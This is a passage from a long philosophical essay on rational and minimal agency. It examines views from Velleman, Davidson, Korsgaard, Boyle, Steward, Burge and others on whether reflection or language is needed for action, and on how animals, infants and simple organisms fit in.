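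In "Three Conceptions of Rational Agency" (1999), he also criticised theories that explain rational action by a higher-order disposition which all agents share, and he included Velleman's among them. He thought such theories could not account for people who deliberately act against their own judgement about what they have reason to do. If the woman's craving and her desire to make sense of herself together outweigh her other motives, the theory shows which motives were stronger, but not that she chose to smoke. Wallace thought that people have a further capacity to choose, distinct from both their judgements and their desires.

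Velleman has an answer to part of this. He thinks considerations can influence us as reasons even when we do not judge them to be good ones, which explains how the woman can act for a reason against her better judgement. But Wallace wanted the choice to be up to her in a stronger sense. Although his view is closer to how deliberation feels from the inside, it leaves the capacity to choose largely unexplained, which Velleman and Bratman were trying to avoid. Bratman says he wants an account of self-government without "a little person in the head who is pulling the strings".

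### Was the agent ever missing?

Alfred Mele defended the standard theory in *Motivation and Agency* (2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, he thought a desire could play the role of the agent only metaphorically. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. He thought an agent is simply a human being who acts.

Velleman can accept that a desire is not a person. A person digests lunch because their stomach and intestines break it down, even though those organs are not the person. Similarly, a person might take part in an action because one of their motives plays a particular role. This reply makes Velleman's proposal intelligible, but it does not show that the desire to make sense of oneself plays that role.

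Mele's other objection is more damaging. He argued that people who fail to identify with a motive still participate in what they do, even if defectively. Velleman raised his voice, picked the insults and hurt his friend. If he later says "that was my resentment speaking", the friend may reasonably take this as an apology for what he did, not as evidence that he did nothing. In Mele's view, the standard theory explains what it is to act intentionally. It was never meant to explain what distinguishes human beings from other agents, or what makes some human actions especially free or wholehearted, so not explaining these things is not a defect.

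Velleman replied that our concept of action depends on paradigm cases, which other cases resemble more or less closely. How closely a case must resemble them to count as an action depends on the context, including what is at stake. He therefore thought it made sense to start with the paradigms. He admitted that he never got beyond them, but he found the human ability to chew gum of little philosophical interest by comparison. He thought the paradigms raise the hardest questions, such as how anyone can choose between possible futures in a world of causes.

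This is a good defence of his choice of subject, but in making it he gives up the claim that the agent is absent from the other cases. If what counts as an action depends on context, a rat's lever-pressing may count for some purposes and not for others, so Velleman's account does not support the no-action claim. Bratman's does not support it either, since he begins by granting that we are purposive agents and then asks what more we are.

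The choice of paradigm is also open to dispute. *Which actions?*, an article on the Brains blog, argues that philosophers concentrate on actions done for reasons because they think these are distinctively human. It claims that our capacity to practise and acquire new skills is at least as distinctive as foresight and planning. A pianist who spends years learning to play would then be as good an example of human agency as someone weighing a job offer.

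Jennifer Hornsby agrees with Mele that an agent is just a human being who acts, but she blames the standard theory for making this hard to see. In *Agency and Alienation*, she imagines Jane, who learns everything about the nerve signals involved in moving an arm from an account that never mentions the organism they occur in. Jane could understand how the arm comes to move without finding anyone who moves it. Hornsby thinks Velleman made a similar mistake when he looked for the agent among mental states. On her view, a woman raises her arm when she tries to raise it and exercises her capacity to do so, and it goes up because she tried.

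As Hornsby admits, this account is circular, because it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise an arm. It will not satisfy anyone who wants to know how a collection of mental states could amount to an agent. But it makes Velleman's problem easier to avoid, since a resentful man can exercise his capacity to speak without knowing why he is speaking so sharply.

### Reflection and its motives

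Even if the agent is present in all these cases, perhaps people are more active when they reflect. Katsafanas argues in *Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency* that this idea is appealing because people confuse three claims: that our choices cause our actions, that our motives do not determine our choices, and that reflecting on our motives suspends their effects. He accepts versions of the first two but thinks the third is false, and that without it there is no reason to treat reflective action as the model of activity.

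A jealous man might wonder whether to read his wife's messages. He steps back from the impulse and asks whether he has any reason to do it. But his jealousy has already made her late meeting look suspicious and her good mood look like guilt, so he decides he has one. His reflection has not suspended the jealousy, and may have given it more influence. *Agency and Reflection*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, cites supporting research in social psychology, which suggests that our attitudes and actions often come from quick, automatic processes, and that when we do reflect, we are usually not questioning them.

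Velleman does not need the third claim. He holds that earlier motives start our behaviour, and that the desire to understand ourselves then regulates it while those motives continue to act on it. But the jealous man also has a story that makes sense of what he is doing, namely that he is being prudent. If a false story is enough, his action is as full-blooded as any other. If the story has to be true, as the example of the quarrel suggests, then many ordinary actions may not be full-blooded, because people are often wrong about their motives.

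Bratman can say that policies protect us from some of these influences. The woman who gave up smoking made her policy in January, perhaps when she was not craving a cigarette, and it forbids her from treating a craving in March as a reason to smoke. But the policy will not help if the craving leads her to think that one cigarette at a party isn't really smoking.

Katsafanas gave a different account of activity in his book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). He proposed that an agent is active if she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew more about the motives that produced it. The jealous man is not active if learning about the effects of his jealousy would change his mind. His account still requires the capacity to approve of one's own actions, so it may exclude most animals. However, it no longer requires people to step back and reflect.

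### Acting without a justification

In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein sets out and resists a further argument, that full-blown agency requires having the concept of a reason. Its first premise is that to act for a reason, an agent must respond to the way in which that reason justifies the action. Suppose a man who is terrified of fire hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave and causes him to do so, but in his panic he does not respond to it as a reason. The second premise is that an agent can respond to a reason as a reason only by thinking of it as one. If both premises are true, anyone who acts for a reason must think that something counts in favour of the action, and practical reasoning must be a search for justification.

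Silverstein rejects this conclusion because people can keep deliberating after they have decided what they have most reason to do. The woman at the party may be certain that she ought to refuse the cigarette and still wonder whether to take it. If so, she must be trying to answer some question other than what she ought to do.

Setiya avoids the conclusion by denying the first premise. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house in his underwear, leaving his family inside. The man admits that the danger to himself does not justify this, but says that it is the reason for which he is running. Setiya thinks that to act for a reason, the man needs only to know the explanation of what he is doing. Silverstein objects that this view separates the capacity to act for a reason from the capacity to respond to justifications, and so fails to explain why the two are always found together. He infers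 that they always are from the claim that it makes sense to criticise every creature we know of that can act for reasons. People who think that apes act for reasons would not accept that claim.

Velleman denies the second premise. Lois Lane can have thoughts about Superman while thinking of him only as Clark Kent. In the same way, Velleman holds, people can respond to a justification while thinking of it only as something that would explain their action. Silverstein prefers this approach but points out that it works only if the two are the same thing, as Clark Kent and Superman are. It isn't enough that the considerations that explain an action always justify it too. Velleman therefore needs to reduce justification to something we can describe without words like "ought" or "reason", a project he has disavowed. Silverstein is willing to accept such a reduction.

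Philosophers who reject any such reduction must either agree with Setiya or accept that agents always act on what they take to be a justification. If Velleman's approach works, an agent can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. It would still need some understanding of its own motives and behaviour, which a spider presumably lacks.

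## Arguments that acting for reasons requires language or self-consciousness

Davidson argued that a creature without a language cannot have even beliefs and desires, let alone an understanding of its own motives. This rules out dogs, which seem to have beliefs and desires. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he says that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is rational, though the infant will probably become so. He thought both lack propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire, intention and shame, which are attitudes towards something that could be true or false. On his view, a creature with any of these attitudes is rational, however confused or mistaken they are.

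### Davidson on belief and language

Together with his theory of action, the argument runs as follows:

1. A being acts only if it does something intentionally, which requires a desire and a belief.
2. A being has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A being has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. So a being without a language never acts.

Davidson defended the second premise by considering surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. According to Davidson, I am surprised only if I notice that my belief was false, and noticing this means having a belief about a belief. He thought that a belief can be correct or mistaken, and that a creature with no idea of being mistaken has no beliefs.

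Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. A man fooled by a plant in this way could discover his mistake. On Davidson's view, the wasp "just does what it does" and has no belief that could be mistaken.

The third premise depends on what Davidson called triangulation. When a small child says "dog", an adult who can see the same animal approves or corrects her. Both respond to the dog and to each other. This helps settle what the child is responding to, since the dog is where their lines of sight meet. The adult's reactions also give her a standard for using the word correctly. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, Davidson writes that without communication there would be "nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong". Murphy imagines two monkeys, one of which mistakes a lion for a gazelle in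 poor light. The other can see that its companion has responded wrongly. A lone monkey might make the same mistake and suffer for it, but Davidson thought it could never come to believe that it had been mistaken.

Davidson admitted that the argument was incomplete. He thought communication was enough for a creature to grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true, but he did not know how to show that it was the only way, though he could not think of another.

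Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the argument fails because no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both its second and third premises true. In a demanding sense, a child has the concept only if she understands that other people can have false beliefs, which many psychologists think happens at about four. But a three-year-old who says that she thinks the ball is under the bed already has a belief about the ball, so on this reading people can have beliefs without the concept. Other psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the concept does not require language.

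In a weaker sense, having the concept of belief means understanding that the world may not be as one takes it to be. Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest that he had this sense in mind, but infants seem capable of surprise long before they speak. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen and then added a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two. Roskies takes this as evidence that they were surprised, and therefore that they had the concept of belief by Davidson's own test.

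Davidson could reply that the infants looked longer because the scene did not match their expectations, not because they realised they had been wrong. The distinction is fair, and experiments on whether animals revise their beliefs when the evidence changes address it more directly. But the more understanding of error he requires, the less obvious it is that every believer has it. Roskies thinks the argument seems convincing only because we use the weaker sense when we ask what believers need and the stronger one when we ask what language provides.

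She also has two objections to triangulation. First, two people can attend to the same thing and respond to each other by pointing or passing it back and forth, so it is unclear why they need to speak. Second, a child can treat an adult's reactions as corrections only if the child already takes the adult to be part of a world outside the child's own mind, so the child cannot have first acquired the idea of such a world from those reactions.

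Another of Davidson's arguments concerns what animals' beliefs would be about. He borrowed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. The dog might believe that the cat is in the oak, in the tree, or in the thing it climbed last time. Davidson thought that nothing could settle which of these the dog believes unless it had many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and can burn. Roskies replies that even if language gives beliefs a definite content, something else might too. She adds that human beliefs may not always be so definite, and that Davidson would not have denied beliefs to a person who happened to be silent.

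If the argument were sound, it would support a version of the no-action claim with language in place of reflective self-control. On that version, Frankfurt's wanton addict, who can talk, would still act. The argument would also support a difference in kind, because Davidson held that propositional attitudes come only as "a matched set" and a creature therefore cannot start with one or two of them. It would support the humans-only claim only if no other being had a language. Davidson said he would not try to decide which species are rational, or whether "all that prevents computers from being rational is their genesis".

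I do not think Davidson's argument succeeds. The claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief is too weakly supported, and by his own account there is a gap in the step from having that concept to having language. These problems remove his main reason for thinking that dogs could not have beliefs, though they do not show that dogs have them.

### Korsgaard on reflective distance

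In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, argues from self-consciousness rather than from a dependence of belief on language. A hungry dog attends to the food in front of it, but a hungry person can also attend to her hunger and how it is prompting her to eat. Korsgaard describes this as backing up from an impulse, which puts some distance between having it and acting on it.

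Suppose a man in a meeting feels an urge to interrupt. Once he is aware that the urge is pushing him to speak, he can ask whether it gives him a reason to. He then has to decide, and even if he gives in, he has treated the urge as good enough to act on. Korsgaard adds that this commits him to a principle. If being annoyed is a reason for him to interrupt today, it is also a reason in any relevantly similar situation. She concludes that self-conscious beings have to decide what counts as a reason, and that other animals do not face this problem.

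In her later books, *Self-Constitution* (2009) and *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she is clear that those animals act. An antelope perceives a lion as something to run from, without first having to work out that lions are bad for antelopes, because instinct and experience have shaped how it perceives the world. Its running is an action because it comes from the antelope's own representation of its situation. But the antelope does not ask whether the way the lion looks to it is a good reason to run.

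Korsgaard also distinguishes intelligence from rationality. An intelligent animal can learn new connections, for example that a certain sound means food is coming. A rational animal can ask whether such a connection justifies what it is about to believe or do. A crow could therefore be very good at solving problems without being rational in her sense.

Korsgaard and Davidson disagree about the dog that chases the cat. Davidson holds that, strictly speaking, the dog is not doing anything, while Korsgaard holds that it is chasing the cat but cannot consider whether it should. Her argument supports the difference-in-kind claim, and her later view is incompatible with the no-action claim. She also thinks that human beings are probably the only animals with this kind of self-consciousness, but that is a separate claim about other species.

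It is less clear that awareness of an impulse must raise a question about reasons. An animal might notice that it is hungry or unsure, and use this to decide where to go, without asking whether its state justifies anything. Korsgaard can reply that such an animal is aware of its state but not aware of it as a ground for acting. This may be true, but then the self-consciousness in her argument already includes some grasp of what a ground is, so she cannot use it to explain how beings come to have that grasp.

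Korsgaard has a better answer to the complaint that people rarely step back from their impulses. A driver changes gear without considering whether to, but he could consider it, and he would not be puzzled if a passenger asked why he did it. The distance from an impulse also need not be complete. Katsafanas points out that motives keep influencing us while we reflect, but this does not refute her, since the jealous man has still asked himself whether to read the messages. It does mean he may have less control over the answer than the image of stepping back suggests.

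### Reasons without the concept of a reason

In "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003), Susan Hurley argued that animals can have reasons of their own without being able to think about reasons in general and without the full range of conceptual abilities. Someone with that full range can combine concepts freely, so if she can think that lions are dangerous and snakes are fast, she can also think that snakes are dangerous. Hurley thought that an agent could act for reasons without this generality. It must be able to pursue an end by different means, use the same means for different ends, and make mistakes, but it may have these abilities in only some parts of its life.

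A monkey, for instance, might infer that one member of its troop outranks another from how each of them treats a third, yet be unable to make the same kind of inference about food. Hurley described such cases as islands of practical rationality. One of her examples was Sheba, a chimpanzee whom Sarah Boysen and her colleagues offered two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and she got the other one. She kept pointing to the larger amount and so kept getting the smaller. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals she had already learned, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger share. It seems she had a reason to choose the smaller amount but could act on it only when no sweets were in sight.

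If Hurley is right, a creature's beliefs and desires can fit together in one area without belonging to the large network that Davidson thought they required. Even if Sheba's skill does not carry over from numerals to sweets, it may be more than a learned trick, because people's reasoning is patchy too. Many people fail a logic puzzle about cards with letters and numbers on them but easily solve one with the same structure about who is old enough to drink beer. We do not conclude that they solved the second puzzle without reasoning.

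In "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009), Hans-Johann Glock argued that an agent can act for a reason without having the concept of a reason. He thought that reasons are usually facts about the world, whereas acting in light of a mental state might require an agent to know about its own mind. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, and she would normally mention her belief that it is raining only if she was unsure. Similarly, an ape that fetches a stick to reach some fruit can act in light of the fact that the fruit is too far away. It has to recognise this fact and respond to it, but it does not have to classify it as a reason.

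Korsgaard could accept this description of what the ape does and still say that the ape does not assess its reason. Whether the ape acts for a reason then depends partly on how an agent must connect the fact with the action. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* interprets Anscombe as holding that a consideration becomes someone's reason when she represents it as related to her action in a way that makes sense of the action from her point of view. A gardener who sprays his lawn to kill weeds sees the spraying as a way to kill them. The ape may likewise see the stick as a way to get the fruit, even though it cannot say so.

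Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe take a similarly modest view of what reasoning about means and ends requires in "Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals" (2017). On their view, an animal has to represent a goal that it has not yet reached and an action as a way of reaching it, and these representations have to guide what it does. It need not consider whether the goal is worth pursuing, or represent any of this in a form like a sentence. It might instead use something like a mental map, much as a person can follow a map to a lake even if she could not put the route into words. A rat that presses a lever purely out of habit does not meet these requirements, but a rat may meet them if it presses the lever because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it.

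These replies weaken Davidson's argument more than Korsgaard's, because his requires that creatures without language have no beliefs or desires at all, while hers requires only that they do not evaluate what moves them. Glock goes further and argues that some animals deliberate. But an ape can deliberate about which stick to use without deliberating about whether to want the fruit, and Korsgaard's argument is mostly about the second kind of deliberation.

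### Boyle against additive theories

In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Matthew Boyle (2016) rejects theories that first explain perceiving and desiring without mentioning any capacity to reflect on reasons, and then add reason as a separate capacity to "monitor" and "regulate" them. He calls these theories "additive". On such a theory, a person who fetches a stool to reach a jar of biscuits is like the ape with the stick, in that both see something they want and find a way to get it, but she can also ask whether she should be eating biscuits. Boyle thinks this way of describing her is mistaken. Velleman's theory looks additive, because in it the drive to understand ourselves regulates our other motives. Korsgaard's image of an impulse from which we step back can also suggest an additive theory.

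Boyle raises two problems for such theories, both modelled on classic objections to Descartes. Descartes held that the mind and the body are distinct substances, and in 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how an immaterial soul could move a body. Boyle's Interaction Problem is the similar question of how reason can interact in the right way with capacities that do not depend on it. When a woman looks out of the window and decides to take an umbrella, her perception gives her a ground for her decision, rather than merely causing it as a bump on the head might. It is hard to see how perception could do this if it had nothing to do with reasons.

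When we change our minds about what is worth having, what we want often changes too. Suppose someone admires a coat in a shop and then learns that it was stolen. She may simply stop wanting it. If her desire were a force independent of her reason, we would expect her judgement only to hold the desire back, which is how it sometimes feels.

Boyle's other objection, the Unity Problem, concerns the word "I". Descartes denied that he was present in his body as a sailor is present in a ship. A sailor sees that the hull is damaged, whereas a person whose leg is injured feels pain. Boyle thinks that additive theories make reason like the sailor, overseeing an animal that perceives and desires. On his view, defenders of these theories then have to explain what entitles a rational being to think of that animal as "I" rather than "it", and so to think "I am hungry" rather than "it is hungry".

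Boyle therefore proposes a "transformative" account, on which reason changes the nature of perception and desire in the animals that have it. A rough comparison is learning to read. Someone who can read usually sees words on a page, without first seeing black marks and then interpreting them. Similarly, when a rational animal wants something, the wanting already involves some view of what makes the thing worth having, so the desire is not a raw urge that the animal later evaluates. On this account, a person's hunger is different in kind from a dog's, rather than the same state with rational oversight added.

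This argument supports a more thorough difference in kind than Korsgaard's, because it places the difference in everything a rational animal perceives or wants, even when the animal is not reflecting. Dogs can still act on this view, but in a different way from people. The argument also leaves open whether humans are the only rational animals.

An additive theorist can reply that independent capacities often work together without any mystery. The sense of balance, for instance, depends partly on vision, although each can function without the other. Elisabeth's question was difficult because Descartes had made the mind and the body so different, whereas perception and reasoning could both be ways in which a brain represents the world. If an animal's perception can represent that it is raining, perhaps reason can use this information as it is. Boyle would ask how such a perception can justify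 a decision rather than just cause it, which is a fair question, but one that many philosophers think has an answer.

The additive theorist can respond to the problem of unity by denying that "I" refers to the overseer. Mele and Hornsby both hold that the agent is the whole human being, who gets hungry and also reflects. This explains why the person who reflects is the one who is hungry, but it does not fully explain why she knows this without having to find it out. I think explaining that knowledge is the more serious part of Boyle's problem.

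Boyle's own account has trouble with states that persist against our judgement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. An unwilling addict still craves the drug after concluding that nothing about it is worth having. The additive picture is most plausible in these cases. A transformative theorist can say that the addict's craving is still a rational animal's desire, though a defective one, which is why he may be ashamed of it or try to justify it. But if reason can transform a desire without making it responsive to reasons, it becomes harder to say what the transformation consists in.

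### How a child could come to reason

Children pose another difficulty for the transformative view. A newborn baby gets hungry and looks at faces but does not reflect on reasons. Twenty years later she does, though she did not start on any particular day. An additive theory can easily describe this change, because it says that she could perceive and desire from the beginning and gradually acquired language and self-control as well. The same account works for our species, whose distant ancestors perceived and desired things before any of them could reason. But if, as the transformative view holds, a rational animal's hunger is a different kind of state from any other animal's, then at some point the child must have stopped having one kind and begun to have the other.

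Defenders of the transformative view disagree about how human infants develop into thinkers. John McDowell, whose *Mind and World* (1994) did much to revive the view, thought that human beings are born as mere animals and become thinkers through their upbringing. They learn a language, and with it what people around them treat as a reason for what. McDowell called the result a second nature and thought it no more mysterious than the results of other kinds of education. Andrea Kern, by contrast, thinks that a human infant is never a mere animal. On her view, its capacities are those of a rational form of life from the start, but they are immature and need teaching to develop fully.

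Kern's answer avoids saying that a child changes from one kind of creature into another. But, as Davidson remarked, we can call a week-old infant rational because of what it will probably become, and it will still differ from an adult in the same ways. Her answer also does not explain the first rational animals, whose parents had no rational form of life to pass on.

A more general defence is that the transformative view concerns how a mature person's capacities depend on one another, not the order in which they appeared. A capacity can develop gradually and still change the others. Four musicians who practise together may be unable to say when they became a quartet. Once they have, the violinist constantly responds to the others, and it would be wrong to describe her as playing alone and also keeping in time. Davidson made a similar point in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997). He said that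 we have words for describing creatures with thoughts and creatures without them, but no good way to describe what comes in between.

This defence shows that gradual development is compatible with a transformation, but not what a two-year-old's desires are like. Suppose she wants the green monkey and not the red one. She cannot say why, and being told that it belongs to her brother does not make her give it up, but she loses interest when she sees that its arm has come off. Her desire responds to some considerations and not to others. If partly transformed desires are like this, they resemble the islands of rationality that Hurley found in animals. A transformative theorist who accepts such desires in the child needs a further reason to deny them to Sheba.

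## Arguments that purposive behaviour is already action

A child can reach for a toy long before she can say why she wants it. Several philosophers who deny that action requires reflection start from this ability. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a dissertation that criticises Velleman and Bratman, argues that reflective thought about action presupposes a more basic power to start and control one's own movements. If a theory cannot explain how a simple movement is the whole creature's doing, adding richer thoughts to the movement's causes will not explain it either.

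The accounts below are attempts to describe this basic power without mentioning reflection. They differ on how simple a creature can be and still have it.

### Steward on settling

In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) accepts Davidson's view that only agents can have beliefs, desires and intentions, but doubts that every agent must have beliefs. If she is right, a dog could be an agent even if Davidson was right that it has no beliefs.

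Some of her evidence concerns how infants think about agents. In one experiment, seven-month-olds watched an object stop just short of another, which then moved. They looked longer at this than when the objects touched, apparently because they expect objects to move only when something hits them. The difference disappeared when people took the place of the objects. In another experiment, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight to the larger one. They seemed to expect it to take the most efficient route to its goal, which they could do without attributing any beliefs to it.

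These results suggest that children have a concept of an agent before they have a concept of belief. We cannot use them to determine which things are agents, since the infants treated a circle on a screen as one. Steward accepts that we can apply the concept wrongly, and she does not base her argument on the experiments.

Steward also considers how adults think about animals. Wittgenstein remarked that a cock calling the hens looks quite different if we imagine that his crowing sets them in motion by some kind of physical causation. Steward asks what we would give up by seeing it that way. We had taken the cock to be a creature that has a body and moves it, that sees and wants things, and that decides exactly where to go, within limits set by instinct. We probably never supposed that he believed his crowing would bring the hens over.

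From this she draws four conditions. An agent can move at least part of its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, has at least simple states such as wanting, perceiving and trying, and settles some matters about how its body moves. Settling a matter means that nothing had fixed it before the agent acted.

In a later chapter with the same title, Steward (2022) illustrates settling with a cow wandering across a field. The cow is not free to give up grazing, but it may be free to take a slightly different path, even if everything beforehand stays the same. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, probably has no such freedom. Steward suspects that a few factors, such as the temperature and acidity of the water, explain nearly all its movements, which would leave it nothing to settle.

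This condition implies that if earlier events determine everything that happens, no cow or person has ever acted. It would be surprising if physicists could discover that nobody has ever made a cup of tea. We also don't need indeterminism to distinguish the cow from the paramecium. Even if the cow's path were determined, it could still depend on what the cow sees and wants, whereas the paramecium may not see or want anything. Steward would reply that a determined path was settled before the cow was born. Someone who finds this reply unconvincing can still accept Steward's other three conditions, none of which requires reflection.

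### Burge on primitive agency

Tyler Burge set a less demanding standard for action in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) and in a 2010 book. Pollon quotes Burge's description of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019). Burge adds that the behaviour must come from the individual's central behavioural capacities and not purely from its subsystems.

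Burge counts something as behaviour only if the whole animal does it, so the small jumps your eyes make as you read don't qualify. Shivering and sneezing are behaviour, and useful to the animal, but he does not count them as actions because peripheral systems produce them. He also excludes a deer's freezing in the headlights, because he thinks the deer's central capacities shut down. He counts swimming, eating and hunting as actions, even in creatures as simple as a paramecium. He does not require actions to be flexible, and he allows that the simplest agency may be mere reaction.

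Pollon objects that Burge never explains what makes a capacity central, which is particularly unclear in an organism without a brain. He argues that on the most natural biological readings, sneezing is as much an action as swimming. If we adjust the reading to fit Burge's examples, we end up requiring the mental representations that Burge wanted to do without. Burge says that he is offering examples and a rough guide, not a definition. Pollon replies that the account is then trivial, because no biological finding could count against it.

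That seems too harsh, since a rough guide can be useful before anyone knows how to make it exact, and swimming does seem to differ from sneezing. But the guide is least helpful where Burge and Steward disagree, because we cannot tell whether the paramecium has a central capacity without knowing what one would be in a single cell.

Pollon's own proposal draws on studies of *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean, and *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga. Each uses several kinds of sensory information to move towards the best overall place for its often competing needs, rather than simply producing one fixed response to one feature of its surroundings. Pollon identifies basic agency with this kind of movement. His proposal is easier to test than Burge's, but it fits walking to the fridge better than scratching an itch, which doesn't involve moving to another place.

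### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, offer a more exact account, on which an agent needs no mental representation of its goals. It must meet three conditions:

- It is an individual that maintains its own boundary with its surroundings. A gas in a container is not, because the container holds it together.
- It is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A kitten whose mother is warming it is not, although the warmth is good for it.
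- It regulates this activity according to a norm of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they do not answer to any norm of hers.

A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all three conditions. It continually rebuilds itself, including its membrane, it drives its own swimming, and it will die if it fails to find food.

The second condition is the hardest to state. We can't say that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we simply measure whether agent or environment has more influence at each moment, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are in almost the same physical situation on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues instead describe the agent as changing the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

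- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), over a period T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetric, with agent and environment each changing in a way that depends on both. The third introduces the asymmetry, because during some period the agent changes some of the conditions. The diver does this when she pushes off. Gravity then pulls her down, but she brought that about. A leg spasm could also have thrown her off the cliff, which is one reason the account needs a norm as well.

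The norm arises because a living thing falls apart unless it keeps doing certain things. A thermostat does not fall apart in a cold room, and the 19 degrees matter only to the people who live there. The full definition, however, does not mention life. It requires a network of processes that depend on one another to keep going. The network must also adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. Barandiaran and colleagues, unlike Burge, think that a central controller cannot do this regulating. If one part of the system enforced a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole, the regulation would be a constraint on the agent rather than something the agent did.

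One difficulty is that agents often do things that damage them, as when an addict injects a drug. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that habits, like bodies, can sustain themselves. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they ground an organism's norms in how its patterns of perceiving and moving maintain themselves. Injecting might then meet a norm of the addict's habit while violating a norm of his body. But if every habit supplies a norm, almost any repeated behaviour will meet one, and it becomes hard to say when an agent has failed by its own standards.

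A follower of Davidson can also accept that bacteria are agents in this minimal sense and say that Davidson was talking about something else. *Why people are atypical agents* argues instead that simple systems governed by feedback, such as insects, should be our prototypes of agency, and that people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are. Velleman, by contrast, started with human action at its best. It is hard to see how looking at insects could decide between these starting points, but what people do without reflecting gives us an argument that does not depend on either.

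### Habit and skill

People change gear and butter toast without reflecting. Steward adds that they also absent-mindedly scratch itches and fiddle with their jewellery. Someone who does this may not intend to, or even want to, but she is still moving her fingers, much as Frankfurt's spider moves its legs. *Can Animals Share Agency* makes a similar point about eating. Its author sometimes eats a sandwich because he thinks he should, and sometimes because it looks like something to be eaten. His dog Smoky eats only in the second way. If the man is acting when he eats like this, it is hard to deny that Smoky is too.

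Quick and skilled responses are more impressive examples. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has no time to deliberate, yet we would still thank her for stopping. A jazz pianist responds to a change in the drumming before she could describe it. Defenders of the standard causal theory can reasonably reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency explains, that their theory never required conscious deliberation. Learned routines can fill in the details of a movement while it serves the agent's longer-term intentions, such as the pianist's intention to play a concert. This reply defends a theory that requires only beliefs, desires and intentions, but not one that requires reflection on each action, since the pianist did not consider this particular phrase.

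An old tradition holds that people act best when they are not thinking about what they are doing. The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text named after a philosopher of the fourth century BCE, tells of Butcher Ding, who carves oxen so smoothly that his knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years. He says that he no longer looks at the ox with his eyes, and that his blade follows the spaces between the joints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Philip Ivanhoe reads this as an account of skill, similar to the modern view that the best experts have stopped relying on rules and reasoning. Eric Schwitzgebel offers a more radical reading, that the early chapters of the book recommend a Way opposed to skill.

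On Ivanhoe's reading, Ding's case reverses Velleman's ranking, because Ding is most fully engaged in what he is doing when he has stopped thinking about it. However, Ding also says that at a difficult joint he slows down, watches closely and barely moves the knife. He can still take care when he needs to, and it took him years to reach the point where he seldom needs to. The story supports the view that excellent action need not involve reflection, but it does not show that a creature incapable of reflection could act as he does.

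### Huckleberry Finn

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly challenged the idea that unreflective actions are good only when they carry out something the agent would approve of on reflection. She used an episode from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has been brought up to believe that helping a slave to escape is stealing, and he sets off to report Jim. But when two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames himself for being weak.

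Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise and is not weak, because he acts for a good reason against his considered judgement. Living alongside Jim has made him aware that Jim is a person much like himself, and this awareness moves him even though he never concludes that Jim ought to be free.

One can doubt her reading. In an earlier essay on the episode, Jonathan Bennett took Huck to be moved by sympathy, which he contrasted with acting on reasons. If Huck merely couldn't bear to see Jim's face when the men took him away, he may not have been responding to the considerations that make it right to protect Jim. But he is clearly doing something on purpose. When the men want to search the raft, he leads them to suspect smallpox on board, and they keep away. The lie is clever and well suited to protecting Jim, though Huck's considered view is that he should give Jim up.

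Huck does reflect, since he has been worrying about Jim for some time, but his reflection isn't what makes him act well. His case counts more against Velleman's picture of the best human action than against a general requirement that agents be able to reflect, which Huck meets.

### The regress of deliberation

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave a more general argument in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012). Deliberating is itself something we do for reasons. A woman wondering whether to leave her job thinks about her mortgage because it bears on the decision, and she stops when more thought would be pointless. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, she would have had to deliberate about whether to think about the mortgage, and before that about whether to deliberate about that, and so on without end. Nobody can do this, so if people ever act for reasons, they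 sometimes do so without deliberating first. Arpaly and Schroeder concluded that we must already be able to respond to reasons, and that deliberation is a tool for improving that ability.

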